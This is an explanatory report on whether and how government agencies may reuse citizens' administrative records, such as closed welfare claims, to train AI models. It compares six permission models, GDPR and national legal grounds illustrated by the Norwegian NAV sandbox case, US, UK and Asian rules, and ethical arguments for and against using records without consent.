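# Consent models for reusing citizen records to train public-sector AI systems

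## What records agencies reuse and the ways they can ask

Government agencies hold records on almost everyone, and some now use those records to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. A permission model determines whether an agency tells nobody, tells people without giving them a say, lets them object, or asks them first.

A welfare office might want to use ten years of closed claims to train a model that predicts which new claimants will need help, so that caseworkers can reach them early. The claims show who applied, what they had earned, what the office paid them and how long they stayed on benefit. The former claimants gave their details to get a payment, and many have had no contact with the office for years. The office has to decide whether it owes them a letter about the new use, a chance to refuse, or a request for permission.

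The claims are administrative records, information that an agency collects to run a service. In *What is administrative data?*, ADR UK, a British programme that gives researchers access to such records, lists exam results, hospital visits, tax files, births, marriages and the electoral register as examples. Secondary use is using a record for any purpose other than the one the agency collected it for, which includes training a model on old claims. The Office for Statistics Regulation applies the same term to official statistics in *Quality Assurance of Administrative Data (QAAD)* (2015).

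People can rarely keep themselves out of these records. A claimant who doesn't report their income gets no money, and a parent has to register a birth. ADR UK promotes this as an advantage of administrative data, which include everyone who comes into contact with a service, whereas surveys depend on people choosing to take part and can miss certain groups.

Even when an agency asks for consent, people may have little room to refuse. In Catalonia, households that fall behind on energy bills can keep a basic supply if they qualify. According to the OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security*, the household must authorise the town to write a report on its finances, and other family members must explicitly agree to checks on their tax data. If they refuse, the household may lose its supply.

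### From closed claims to a working model

Three real projects resemble the welfare office's plan. NAV, the Norwegian labour and welfare administration, wanted to predict in week 17 of a person's sick leave whether they would still be off work in week 26, when the law calls for a meeting with the employer. It examined the plan with Datatilsynet, the country's data protection authority, which published the results in *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022). Räz built research models on real Swiss unemployment records in *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (2025), though Swiss employment offices do not use statistical profiling. Estonia has gone furthest, as its unemployment fund has scored jobseekers with a machine-learning tool since 2020. The OECD's *OTT2* (2026) describes the current version.

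**Extract.** The office copies individual closed claims from the caseworkers' system. The UK government, in *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026), tells departments that summary tables are generally unsuitable for training, because aggregation removes the detail and variance a model needs. But the office may not need every column. Räz started with 57 pieces of information per jobseeker, and a model that used only the five most important still scored just under 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The files still carry names and addresses at this stage, so this is the easiest time to write to people and to drop the claims of anyone who has said no.

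A claim file covers only the claim, so the office will want to link it to other files. Räz combined six datasets, including previous jobs, insurance payments and the region where the person was looking for work. Estonia's tool draws on several public registries. Linking changes what a person would be agreeing to. Someone who does not mind the office reusing their payment history may mind a great deal if the office adds a diagnosis. NAV's plan included diagnoses, past sick leave and the free text on doctors' notes. Linking also adds paperwork, since each source has its own commitments about how its data will be used. One British team needed more than a year to align privacy notices across departments before it could begin an AI analysis of public consultations.

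Pseudonymised data, which agencies often call "de-identified", are records in which a code replaces names and other direct identifiers, while each person's rows stay linked. Developers no longer see whose records they are using, although a rare combination of birth year, town, diagnosis and dates can still identify someone. The agency must also decide whether to keep the key that matches codes to names. Keeping it lets the agency find and delete the rows of a person who objects later, while destroying it protects everyone a little better but makes a later objection very hard to honour.

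Before fitting the model, somebody must turn "needed help" into a yes or a no. Räz counted a jobseeker as long-term unemployed if they drew benefits in each of the first 12 months, which about a fifth did. Software then fits the model by adjusting its numbers until its predictions agree as closely as possible with what happened to each past claimant. After that, deleting a person's row from the data does not remove their influence from the model unless the office fits it again.

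The office tests the model on claims that it held back from training. Räz trained on one year, checked on the next, and held back 2019 for a final test. These are people's records too, so a refusal ought to cover them. Testing also shows how often the model will be wrong. When Räz set the cut-off to catch 80% of those who went on to long-term unemployment, the model classified 63% of all jobseekers correctly. If a fifth of jobseekers are in that group, the model flags roughly 49 of every 100 people, and only 16 of those 49 go on to long-term unemployment.

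At deployment, the model starts to score new claimants, and a caseworker sees the result. NAV planned to show its advisers the prediction with three factors pointing to a longer absence and three to a shorter one. In Estonia the score already determines who receives mandatory counselling. Under a pilot dating from April 2026, the roughly 20% of new jobseekers with the lowest risk no longer receive it. The office could tell new claimants about the score at this point, or let them ask for a decision without it, but neither step gives former claimants a choice about the use of their records in training.

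Räz found that model accuracy declined from year to year, probably because the jobseekers and the labour market changed, and Estonia periodically retrains its model on new data. With retraining, a claimant whom the office scores this year is in the training set a few years later. The office will therefore need permission repeatedly, for as long as it runs the model.

### How training differs from a statistical study

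Until the office fits the model, its work could be ordinary research. A statistician would also extract, link and pseudonymise the claims, but would then end the study by publishing a finding about claimants in general, for instance that people over 50 stay on benefit longer.

The office can go on using a trained model after the project has ended and the claims have been deleted, and it can copy the model to another agency as easily as any other file. Outside firms are often involved. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), contractors had a part in 72% of the fully operational AI uses for which US agencies gave details. A model may also retain traces of individuals, which is a small worry for a formula with a hundred or so coefficients and a larger one for a language model trained on caseworkers' notes. The campaign group Privacy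 International, in *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, raises the further concern that an agency may keep people's data after launch in order to feed them back into the model.

The office may also use the model, unlike a table of averages, to score the people who supplied the data. A former claimant who loses another job and claims again gets a score based partly on their own earlier claim.

The line between statistics and profiling is not sharp, because both can use the same method. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is also the most common technique for predicting long-term unemployment in OECD countries; Räz cites a survey in which six of them used it. An equation from a journal article becomes a profiling tool when somebody applies it to a named claimant. NAV raised this problem in a presentation, asking whether an agency that may perhaps use its data for analysis to guide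 its own work may also use it to develop a product. The answer depends on whether the result is applied to individuals. An office that told people "we use your data for statistics" has not told them about that use.

### Six permission models

Consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing personal data. Public bodies usually act under statute and, as Datatilsynet explains, do not then need each person's consent. An agency can still choose to give people more say than its legal ground requires. The options below are ordered from the least say to the most specific agreement.

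With **no notice**, the welfare office trains its AI system on the claims and tells nobody. A former claimant could find out only by accident, perhaps from a newspaper.

**Notice only** means the office tells people what it will do but gives them no way to refuse. It might write to every former claimant or put a page on its website, which far fewer people will see. Someone who dislikes the plan can complain, but their claim stays in the training data.

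Under an **opt-out**, the office would write to former claimants, explain the model, and give them a form and a deadline for objecting. It would use the claims of everyone who doesn't object, including people who never open the letter.

The remaining three are forms of opt-in, where the office uses a claim only if the person agrees. Under **broad consent**, the person agrees once to a range of future uses, usually within a stated area and under stated oversight. The office might ask to use old claims "for research and tools that improve benefit services", with a committee approving each project. That consent would cover the prediction model and, if the committee approves it, a later one that forecasts rent arrears.

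With **dynamic consent**, the agency asks for permission online and people can change their answer at any time. The former claimant logs in and sees that the office used their claim for the prediction model and now proposes a second project. This works only for people who have an account and keep checking it.

**Specific consent** is agreement to one described project, with a stated model, purpose and set of records, such as ten years of claims. If the office later wants to predict rent arrears, it has to write to everybody again.

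The biggest change in the list comes between opt-out and broad consent, because the models up to opt-out include people who do not answer, while those from broad consent onward exclude them. With ten years of closed claims, many people will not answer because they have moved house, changed their names or died.

Agencies can also mix the options. The Catalan procedure does so within a single application, where the town may check the applicant's own circumstances unless the applicant objects but needs explicit consent for relatives' tax data. The public consortium that runs the system has proposed presuming consent, with an opt-out, for essential benefits. (All of this concerns checking whether a household qualifies, and none of it concerns training.)

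### How widely governments use AI

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of the 36 member countries it surveyed use AI in at least one area of government. Germany and the United States did not take part. In 2025, 31 of the 36 countries (86%) used AI for internal processes, compared with 70% of the countries surveyed in 2023, and 27 (75%) used it in public services, up from 67%.

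The White House budget office lists 3,611 federal uses of AI in 2025. *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (Global Government Forum, 2026) reports a rise of 105% in a year, while Brookings, which starts from a higher total for 2024, puts it at 69%. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the increase probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also pointed to NASA, which had just reported 425 uses, up some 2,260%. Agencies classed 445 of the federal uses as high-impact, and nearly 60% of those with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

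These totals don't show how many systems were trained on citizens' records. A civil servant who drafts a letter with a commercial chatbot counts as AI use, and so does the German employment agency's tool for sorting job adverts, which it trained on about 600,000 old adverts from employers. Räz cites a narrower survey that is more relevant to welfare offices, covering statistical profiling of jobseekers in 13 countries. Three of them used machine learning or "big data" models, and the other ten used more traditional ones. Citizens would struggle to count these systems themselves, because only six of the OECD's 36 countries have an open register of the algorithms that government uses.

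### Two tests: trust and data

An agency can ask two questions about each of the six options. One is how the option affects trust, meaning people's willingness to keep dealing openly with the office. A claimant who feels tricked may leave something out of the next application or not apply at all. Public support for AI in this area is already limited. In an OECD survey across 27 countries, only 40% of respondents thought that using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes was good for users. That question was about handling applications, and people may be more or less favourable to training AI on old ones.

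The choice of consent model also affects the data. Administrative records are valuable because they cover nearly everyone, and each refusal reduces that coverage. A few random refusals would hardly matter to a model trained on a million claims. But if the former claimants who moved most often are also the least likely to answer a letter, an opt-in would remove many of the people who had the hardest time. The model would then perform worst on the claimants the office built it to find.

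## Checking whether the law allows the reuse

The welfare office can check its plan against the law by asking five questions in this order. Are the claims personal data? What legal ground covers the training? Is training compatible with the purpose for which the office collected the claims? Do the claims contain sensitive data? Does a statute specifically mention this use? A clear statute can settle most of the other questions. Without one, a plan can fail even if the other answers seemed good, as NAV found.

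The questions follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which also applies in Norway. The UK has its own version, and the United States and much of Asia have different rules.

### Are the claims personal data?

Under the GDPR, information is personal if it relates to a living person whom somebody could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. Pseudonymised claims are clearly personal while the office holds the key to the codes. Destroying the key makes them anonymous only if the remaining columns can't be used to identify anyone by such means. The claims of people who have died fall outside the GDPR, though national law may protect them.

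The office still needs a legal ground if it sends the coded file to a contractor. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a coded file can be personal data for the body with the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. That may lighten the contractor's duties, but the office still holds personal data.

### What legal ground covers the training?

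Article 6(1) of the GDPR lists six legal grounds: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public task and legitimate interests. Companies often rely on legitimate interests to train AI, but public authorities can't use that ground when they carry out their tasks. The natural ground for the welfare office is the public task in Article 6(1)(e), which covers processing that is necessary for a task in the public interest or for exercising official authority. Because the processing must be necessary, the office would struggle to justify copying all 57 columns if it could build an equally good model from five.

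Article 6(3) also requires the public task to have a basis in EU or national law. So the office has to find a provision in its own legislation that covers training, but benefits legislation is mostly about deciding and paying claims.

### Consent as a legal ground, choice as a safeguard

Asking former claimants for consent usually can't make up for a missing legal provision. Consent is valid only if people give it freely, and Recital 43, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, warns against relying on it where there is a clear imbalance of power, in particular when a public authority is asking. Someone waiting for a benefit decision can't be sure that leaving a tick box about AI training empty won't count against them.

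The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, does not entirely rule out consent for public bodies. Its 2020 guidelines give the example of a town that offers to email residents about roadworks, where nobody loses anything by declining. A letter asking for consent from someone whose claim closed six years ago is closer to this example than a tick box on a live application. But many former claimants expect to need the office again, and they don't know whether a refusal will be recorded on their file.

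Consent is also an unreliable legal ground because people can withdraw it at any time. The guidelines bar an agency from switching to another ground if the consent turns out to be invalid, so one badly worded form could leave it without a legal ground for its whole training set.

The office can instead rely on the public task as its legal ground and still let people refuse. The choice is then an added safeguard, and a flaw in the form doesn't by itself make the training unlawful. An opt-out can only work this way, because the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act for consent and silence doesn't count. Notice only and no notice also need a legal ground other than consent. Only the three forms of opt-in can use consent as their legal ground, though they don't have to.

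The office should be candid about which of the two it is offering. The Board considers it unfair to tell people that processing rests on their consent while relying on something else, since they will expect a refusal to stop more than it does. A former claimant who opts out of training hasn't stopped the office from keeping the claim for its auditors. (People also have a separate legal right to object to public-task processing, which the office can refuse in some cases.)

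### Is training compatible with the original purpose?

The purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) bars an agency from processing data in a way incompatible with the purposes for which it collected them. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging compatibility, and agencies may consider others.

The first factor is the link between the old purpose and the new one. The office collected the claims to pay and support unemployed people, and a model that helps caseworkers reach them early is close to that purpose. A fraud-detection model trained on the same records would have a weaker link. The context of collection counts against the office, because claimants had little choice about handing over their details. So does the nature of the data if the files include diagnoses. The possible consequences are mild at first, since training on a closed claim changes nothing for the former claimant,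 but they grow if that person claims again and the model scores them. The last factor is safeguards. Pseudonymisation helps the office's case, and an opt-out would too.

None of the factors has a fixed weight, so two careful lawyers could disagree about the early-help model. I expect fewer lawyers would defend the fraud model.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a compatible reuse needs its own legal ground. According to Recital 50, the ground that allowed the collection is enough. Critics answer that a recital can't override the articles, which require a legal ground for every act of processing. An agency that wants to be safe will find a ground for the training as well, which in the public sector means looking again at its own legislation.

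The GDPR makes it easier to reuse records for scientific research and statistics. It presumes that these uses are compatible with the original purpose if the agency applies the safeguards in Article 89, such as collecting no more data than it needs and using data that don't identify anyone where that is enough. Recital 159 defines research broadly and includes technological development. A project like Räz's, which ended in a published article, falls well within that meaning.

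Reuse is harder to justify as research or statistics when the project ends in a working tool. Recital 162 of the GDPR excludes from "statistical purposes" any result that supports decisions about a particular person, such as a score shown to a caseworker. An office could plausibly treat the work as research up to the final test and then find another legal basis for everything after it. But if it always planned to deploy the model, a regulator may not accept that the earlier work was research.

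### Are the data sensitive?

Article 9 prohibits processing data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, along with genetic data and biometric data used for identification, unless one of its exceptions applies. An agency that relies on an exception also needs a legal ground from Article 6. The exceptions that fit a welfare office cover social security law, substantial public interest, and research or statistics, and each again depends on EU or national law. Explicit consent is another exception, but it has the weaknesses already described.

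An office may overlook some of the sensitive data in its records. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court of Justice held that the name of a person's partner falls under Article 9 if it indirectly reveals sexual orientation. Housing and family claims contain many partners' names.

Dropping the sensitive column is often simplest, but it makes the model harder to check for discrimination. Datatilsynet ran into this problem with NAV. It distinguished between testing for unfair outcomes with information the model already uses and adding new information for the test, which means processing more personal data to protect the same people. The EU has been working on this problem. *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, from ztfr.eu, describes an Article 4a of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 AI law, that would allow the deliberate use of sensitive data to find and correct bias.

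### The NAV case: a ground for use, a doubtful ground for training

NAV had decent answers about its sick-leave model until it reached its own statutes. It worked on the case with Datatilsynet from spring to autumn 2021 in the regulator's sandbox, where Datatilsynet advises on real projects. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) describes the sandbox as a regulatory experiment that began in 2020 and takes four projects a year. The advice is not binding, and the regulator cannot waive the law. NAV arrived with a tool almost ready to use and its legal assessments done.

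NAV relied on the public task as its legal ground, and on the social security exception in Article 9(2)(b) for diagnoses and other health data. Both need support in Norwegian law. Datatilsynet explained that the law doesn't have to mention the exact processing, but it has to be clear enough for people to foresee how the state will use their data and to protect them from arbitrary treatment. The law should be clearer when the processing is more intrusive.

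NAV pointed to three main provisions. The first requires it to hold the week-26 meeting unless the meeting is obviously unnecessary. The second lets it collect the information it needs for its work. The third, a general rule for Norwegian agencies, requires it to inform itself as well as possible before it decides a case.

These provisions suit **the use of the model** quite well. An adviser has to judge whether a particular person's meeting is unnecessary, and a forecast of how long that person will be off work is directly relevant. NAV concluded that it needed no special authority for the method as long as the processing was proportionate and necessary, and Datatilsynet accepted that NAV could have a legal ground for using the model as decision support.

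The provisions fit the training poorly. To train the model, NAV would process the records of a great many people who are no longer on sick leave and for whom no decision about a meeting is needed, and much of this would be health data. Datatilsynet thought that the provisions, read naturally, did not cover this, and doubted that they were specific enough. Since NAV could lawfully use the model only if it had lawfully developed it, the doubt about training applied to the whole project.

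One can argue that using the model should require clearer law than training it, since training changes nothing for the people in the old records, while a forecast can change what happens to a sick person next month. Datatilsynet instead judged intrusiveness by the volume and sensitivity of the data and by whether the provisions let former patients foresee the new use. It seems right about foreseeability, since a person who sent in a doctor's note in 2015 had no reason to expect it to be used for training. But the objection about consequences is good, so perhaps a statute for training could be fairly short if it kept the old records out of decisions about the same people.

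An opt-out would not have made NAV's reuse of the records lawful, because a safeguard can't replace a missing legal basis. Consent probably wouldn't provide one either, since people depend on NAV for sick pay and may not feel free to refuse. Datatilsynet recommended legislation, partly because a public consultation and a vote in parliament would give the use of old records democratic legitimacy.

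The legal ground for use also has limits. NAV would eventually like to fully automate the decision about the meeting, but Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Datatilsynet thought that summoning someone could have such an effect, because a person who doesn't turn up may ultimately lose their sick pay. Leaving someone out is less serious if they can still ask for a meeting. Even with an adviser involved, the decision may become automatic in practice if busy staff accept every forecast.

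Denmark's data protection authority, also called Datatilsynet, makes the same distinction in *The use of artificial intelligence by public authorities* (2023), which treats the legal grounds for training an AI system separately from those for operating it.

### Statutes that authorise training

Norway has begun to write such provisions. In its 2025–26 session the parliament passed *Lovvedtak 71*, which lets Husbanken, the state housing bank, process housing-benefit data when this is necessary to test, run and develop its IT systems. The government's bill, *Endringar i bustøttelova*, limits this to cases where anonymous or fictitious data would not do. By the standard that Datatilsynet applied to NAV, "develop IT systems" is an improvement but still a little vague, because a claimant might take it to mean software updates rather than training a model on their file.

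**Article 59 of the AI Act** explicitly allows an agency to develop, train and test AI in a regulatory sandbox under the Act, using personal data lawfully collected for other purposes. The permitted areas include public health, transport safety and the "efficiency and quality of public administration and public services". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 59*, it applies from 2 August 2026.

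The European Commission's *Article 59* lists ten conditions that the agency must meet. The data must be necessary for meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. The data must stay in an isolated environment that only authorised people can enter. Nothing done in the sandbox may lead to decisions that affect the people in the data, and the agency must delete the data when it leaves the sandbox. A public authority's website must carry a short summary of the project. The agency does not have to ask anybody for consent, though people keep their other rights. The European Commission's *Recital 140* adds that Article 59 is meant to be the legal basis under both Article 6(4) and the substantial public interest exception in Article 9.

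This would answer most of the doubts in a case like NAV's, but two difficulties remain. Article 59 covers data only while the project is in the sandbox, so the office needs another legal basis each time it retrains the model later. It is also debatable whether using the model to score a former claimant who returns counts as a decision resulting from the sandbox.

Article 59 requires the police to have a specific law for sandbox training, and it leaves other national laws on training in place. Several German states have passed such laws for their police. Hamburg added a section on training and testing "learning IT systems" to its police data law at the start of 2025, and Baden-Württemberg and Berlin adopted training powers later that year. The wording differs, but these laws usually let the police train on unaltered records if they need unaltered data, or if anonymising the records would be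 impossible or take disproportionate effort.

These laws name the use, so they would pass the test that NAV failed, but their limits are weaker than those in Article 59. Large, messy datasets meet the effort condition almost by definition, and police files hold details of victims and witnesses as well as suspects. In 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down rules in Hesse and Hamburg on automated analysis of police data because their thresholds were too low for such a serious intrusion. That judgment concerned searching data for leads and did not extend its reasoning to training, but anyone challenging these laws would start from it.

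### The UK's 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the compatibility test in the UK's version of the GDPR. It keeps the test's five factors and adds a list of purposes that count as compatible without weighing the factors, such as detecting crime, safeguarding vulnerable people and assessing tax. Ministers can extend the list by regulation. AI training isn't on it, so a welfare office would have to argue that the training is compatible under the five factors or that it counts as research.

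The Act defines scientific research broadly, including commercial work and technological development that can reasonably be described as scientific. However, the research rules exclude processing for decisions about a particular person, except in approved medical research. The office could study its claims under these rules but would have trouble relying on them once it put the model into use.

The Act also makes reuse harder for an agency that originally collected data on the basis of consent. It must usually ask for consent again, whereas an agency that relied on its public task can use the five factors. Choosing consent because it seemed more respectful would therefore leave an agency with fewer options for reuse later.

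### The EU's Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes included a new Article 88c, which would recognise AI development as a legitimate interest, and a narrower definition of personal data. Member states initially rejected the AI article in their draft of April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In September, an industry coalition complained in its *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that only a recital on the subject was left.

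The article came back in October. The member states agreed their position on the 21st, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. It also reports that companies with a legitimate interest could train on personal data without pseudonymising them, subject to a right to object. The campaign group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026) and argues that the new article, now numbered 88bis, adds no real safeguards.

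This dispute matters less to the welfare office because public authorities can't use legitimate interests for their tasks, so the new article would give the office no legal ground that it lacks today. It might matter to a contractor that wants to keep the claims and use them to improve its own products, and an office would do well to forbid that in the contract.

Other parts of the package affect agencies more directly. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council of the EU kept the existing definition of personal data, so pseudonymised claims remain personal data for the office. The Council also wants standards for pseudonymisation and rules that allow some sensitive data in AI training. An earlier Council draft would treat reuse for scientific research as compatible without a further test under Article 6(4). But it ties research to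 autonomy, independence and the growth of scientific knowledge, so an in-house project to build a scoring tool might not qualify.

None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, before talks with the Council begin. The committees' joint draft from June largely preserves the existing safeguards on people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until the talks end, agencies have to work with the GDPR as it stands.

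### The United States: consent with large exceptions

Under the Privacy Act of 1974, a federal agency may not disclose a person's record without their written consent unless one of about a dozen exceptions applies. The Act protects citizens and permanent residents, and it covers files from which an agency retrieves records by name or identifying number. Schwartz and Trujillo (2026), in *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, trace the law to the enemies lists and political snooping of the McCarthy and Watergate years and to worries that computers would add to such abuses.

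Two exceptions cover most of what an agency would want to do with training data:

- **Need to know.** Employees of the agency may see a record if they need it for their duties. An agency that trains a model on its own claims with its own staff can argue that this is enough. There is no separate test of whether training is compatible with the reason for collection.
- **Routine use.** An agency may disclose records outside its walls for a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected them, if it has published that use in advance. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989) a federal appeals court required a meaningful degree of convergence between the two purposes.

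Agencies publish routine uses in system of records notices in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and allow 30 days for comments on a new use. Very few claimants read the Federal Register. The Act's general rule is consent, but in practice it allows an agency to go ahead with notice only.

Since 2025 the federal government has tested these exceptions by combining records on a scale that the Act's drafters were trying to prevent. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Schwartz and Trujillo call the consolidation unlawful and describe three waves. The consolidation began with DOGE, the cost-cutting team that President Trump set up in January 2025, continued with agencies passing data to the immigration enforcement agency ICE, and then turned to state voter rolls.

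The courts have given mixed answers:

| Records | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Social Security | In April 2025 a federal judge in Maryland barred DOGE staff from records that identify people, finding that the government had not shown a need for them. In June the Supreme Court lifted the order while the case went on. |
| Treasury, Education and federal personnel files | An appeals court threw out a similar injunction in August 2025, by two votes to one. |
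| Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes) | In August 2025 a judge in California stopped ICE from using the participating states' data. In December he allowed it to have basic details such as addresses. |
| Tax | In November 2025 a judge in Washington blocked the tax agency's sharing of addresses with ICE, relying on the separate law on tax secrecy. |
| Voter rolls | In January 2026 a judge in California dismissed the Justice Department's demand for the state's full list, partly on Privacy Act grounds. |

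These cases matter to an agency that plans to train a model, although none of them is about training. The agency would rely on the same need-to-know exception, and the Supreme Court's order let a team with a very broad claim of need keep its access during the lawsuit. The tax case went better for the people in the records because Congress had written a specific secrecy rule for tax data. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *To Unmake the Surveillance State, Rethink the Privacy Act*, argues that the Act needs wider coverage and independent oversight. The United States has no counterpart to Datatilsynet that an agency could consult before it starts.

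### India, Japan and South Korea

All three countries let agencies reuse some records without consent and apply lighter rules to research or statistics. They differ in how far an agency can justify a new use by argument.

| | Reuse by an agency without consent | Research and statistics | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **India** (Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023) | Only for the "legitimate uses" listed in section 7, which include state benefits and functions under a law | Exempt, if nobody uses the data for a decision about a specific person | The government issued the rules in November 2025; the main duties start in May 2027 |
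| **Japan** (Act on the Protection of Personal Information) | Inside the agency, where its legal duties require it and there are reasonable grounds | Allowed where this is the only purpose | A government bill of 2026 drops the consent requirement for sharing data solely to compile statistics, including some AI development |
| **South Korea** (Personal Information Protection Act) | Where unavoidable for duties set by law, or reasonably related to the original purpose | Allowed with pseudonymised data | A 2026 amendment raises the top fine to 10% of turnover; separate bills would allow AI development on data in their original form, with the regulator's approval |

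India's closed list is the strictest of the three in form. An Indian welfare office can't argue that training is close enough to the original purpose, because the Act has no compatibility test. It has to fit the training into one of the listed uses. The listed use for benefits applies only if the person has already consented to the state using their data for some benefit, or if the data come from a database the central government has designated. The government can also exempt whole agencies from the Act, so the list is much less closed than it looks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) discusses a constitutional challenge to the Act.

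## Deciding whether people are owed a choice

A welfare office with clear statutory authority could lawfully train its model on closed claims without asking anyone. Whether it should give former claimants a say is a moral question. Most of the careful arguments on both sides come from medical ethics, because hospitals hold millions of records that researchers want to use. Those arguments need checking before anyone applies them to benefits or taxes.

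### The case for using records without asking

The best-known argument starts with a child drowning in a shallow pond. The philosopher Peter Singer wrote in 1972 that a passer-by ought to wade in, since muddy clothes matter very little next to a death. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, turn this into a "duty of easy rescue" and apply it to health records. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

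1. If an act costs a person little and greatly benefits others, the person ought to do it. The same holds when many people each bear a small cost and the benefit comes from all of them together.
2. Research on existing health records greatly benefits others.
3. Contributing a record costs a patient very little.
4. So patients ought to contribute their records.
5. Asking for consent would lose many records and distort the results.
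6. So where the risk is minimal, researchers may use the records without asking.

The collective part of premise 1 matters for training data because adding or removing one record makes no difference to a model. Porsdam Mann and colleagues imagine that everyone could end the blood shortage by each posting a few millilitres of blood in a special vial. Each person ought to send one, even though no single vial would end the shortage.

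For premise 3, they count the burden as the risk of a privacy breach. Using the US government's list of large breaches, they estimate that healthcare providers expose the records of about 0.02% of people a year, compared with a 0.7% yearly chance of injury on the road. They call the estimate very rough. They exclude the biggest leaks, which came from data-management companies, on the grounds that such companies don't do research and would have leaked the records anyway. Including those leaks raises the figure to about 0.33%. The exclusion is fair for files that stay where they are, but less so for a training set that an agency copies and sends to a contractor.

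They think researchers should still ask for consent when the risk is more than minimal, as it may be in studies of rare diseases or mental health, unless asking is impracticable and the benefit is very large. They also propose a public fund to compensate people harmed by a breach, without requiring proof of fault.

There is a gap between steps 4 and 6, since people have many duties that nobody may force them to carry out, such as visiting a sick friend. Ballantyne and Schaefer (2018), in *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research*, try to close it. They accept that citizens have an obligation to take part in health research, but that conscripting people into drug trials would be wrong. They argue that research on existing files is different because it doesn't touch anyone's body or change the course of anyone's life, so enforcing the obligation is tolerable as long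 as the risks are small.

In many countries an ethics committee can waive consent where asking is impractical. That test can be awkward because it may be practicable to ask people even when their refusals will bias the study, as *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?* points out. Ballantyne and Schaefer would drop the test and have committees judge the public good instead, under strict conditions. Sponsors could not suppress results, nobody could patent or commercialise them, and the public would have to be able to search a list of approved studies. They limit the proposal to public-sector health data, which cover most citizens and which the public paid to collect, and they would prefer a legislature to approve it.

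Another argument is about fairness. Patients today benefit from what researchers learned from earlier patients, so refusing to contribute can look like free riding, a charge that *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* reports from the literature. In British focus groups described in *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, one participant acknowledged this benefit, saying "I wouldn't be here now but for people consenting". But that participant was crediting people who had agreed to contribute, and the focus groups also saw consent as a foundation for trust.

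Critics object that many people get little from medical research. Ballantyne and Schaefer reply that nearly everyone gains from vaccines and clean water, and that patients with the most data have usually received the most care. The second reply doesn't carry over to welfare, where a long claim file may belong to someone whom the office refused, investigated and then reinstated on appeal.

Finally, one can argue that nobody is wronged by a use they took for granted. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe privacy as depending on context, so that patients expect doctors to share information for treatment but not with an employer. Evidence on what people expect is mixed. Hill, Turner and colleagues (2013), in *Let's get the best quality research we can*, report that a few British participants were surprised that researchers weren't already using medical records, but opinion was evenly split on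 whether researchers could do so without asking first. An agency can also make almost any use expected by announcing it, but the announcement doesn't remove any unfairness.

### Ploug's replies

Ploug (2020) challenges the easy-rescue, no-harm and consent-bias arguments in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*. He concludes that people have at most an imperfect duty to contribute, meaning a duty to help others in some way while choosing how.

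**Easy rescue.** Ploug objects that a duty of rescue is a duty to prevent harm, and that Porsdam Mann and colleagues extend it to providing benefits. Nobody is obliged to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing, even if the toy is cheap and would delight the child. Ploug is right, but Porsdam Mann and colleagues could limit premise 1 to serious harm and keep most of their conclusion, because much medical research does aim to prevent harm. A welfare office would find the narrower premise harder to meet, since faster processing and lower costs would no longer count.

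He also argues that anyone who must prevent as much harm as possible could do better by giving to famine relief or donating a kidney, because research often leads nowhere. This argument is weaker, because letting researchers use a record takes no time or money, so a person can do that and still give to famine relief.

The philosopher Patricia Greenspan gives a narrower account, in which the strict duty of rescue covers only accident victims whom we come across and whom nobody else can help. On her account, the duty doesn't extend to research, because research helps unknown patients years from now. Ploug is correct about that too, though Porsdam Mann and colleagues never relied on Greenspan's account. The two sides disagree about how much people owe to strangers, and data ethics can't settle that question.

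**No harm.** Ploug's objection is stronger here. He notes that a leak can cause shame and worry even if nobody misuses the data, and that some harms don't require a leak. Surveys find that 12 to 15% of patients have withheld information from health staff because of privacy concerns. A study that estimated the yearly healthcare cost of people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 at about €1,400 above the average could increase prejudice against them, however secure its data. So a low rate of breaches can't establish premise 3 by itself.

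But giving each person a choice is a poor remedy for some of these harms. Publishing the weight study harms patients who refused to take part as much as those who agreed. Ploug answers that people can detect a harmful project, withdraw and encourage others to do the same. Organised patients can do this, but it is optimistic to expect it of everyone else. Group harms are a better reason to have someone examine the whole project than to give each person a choice. The surveys on withholding information don't show that research without consent causes it, because they measure worry about health records in general.

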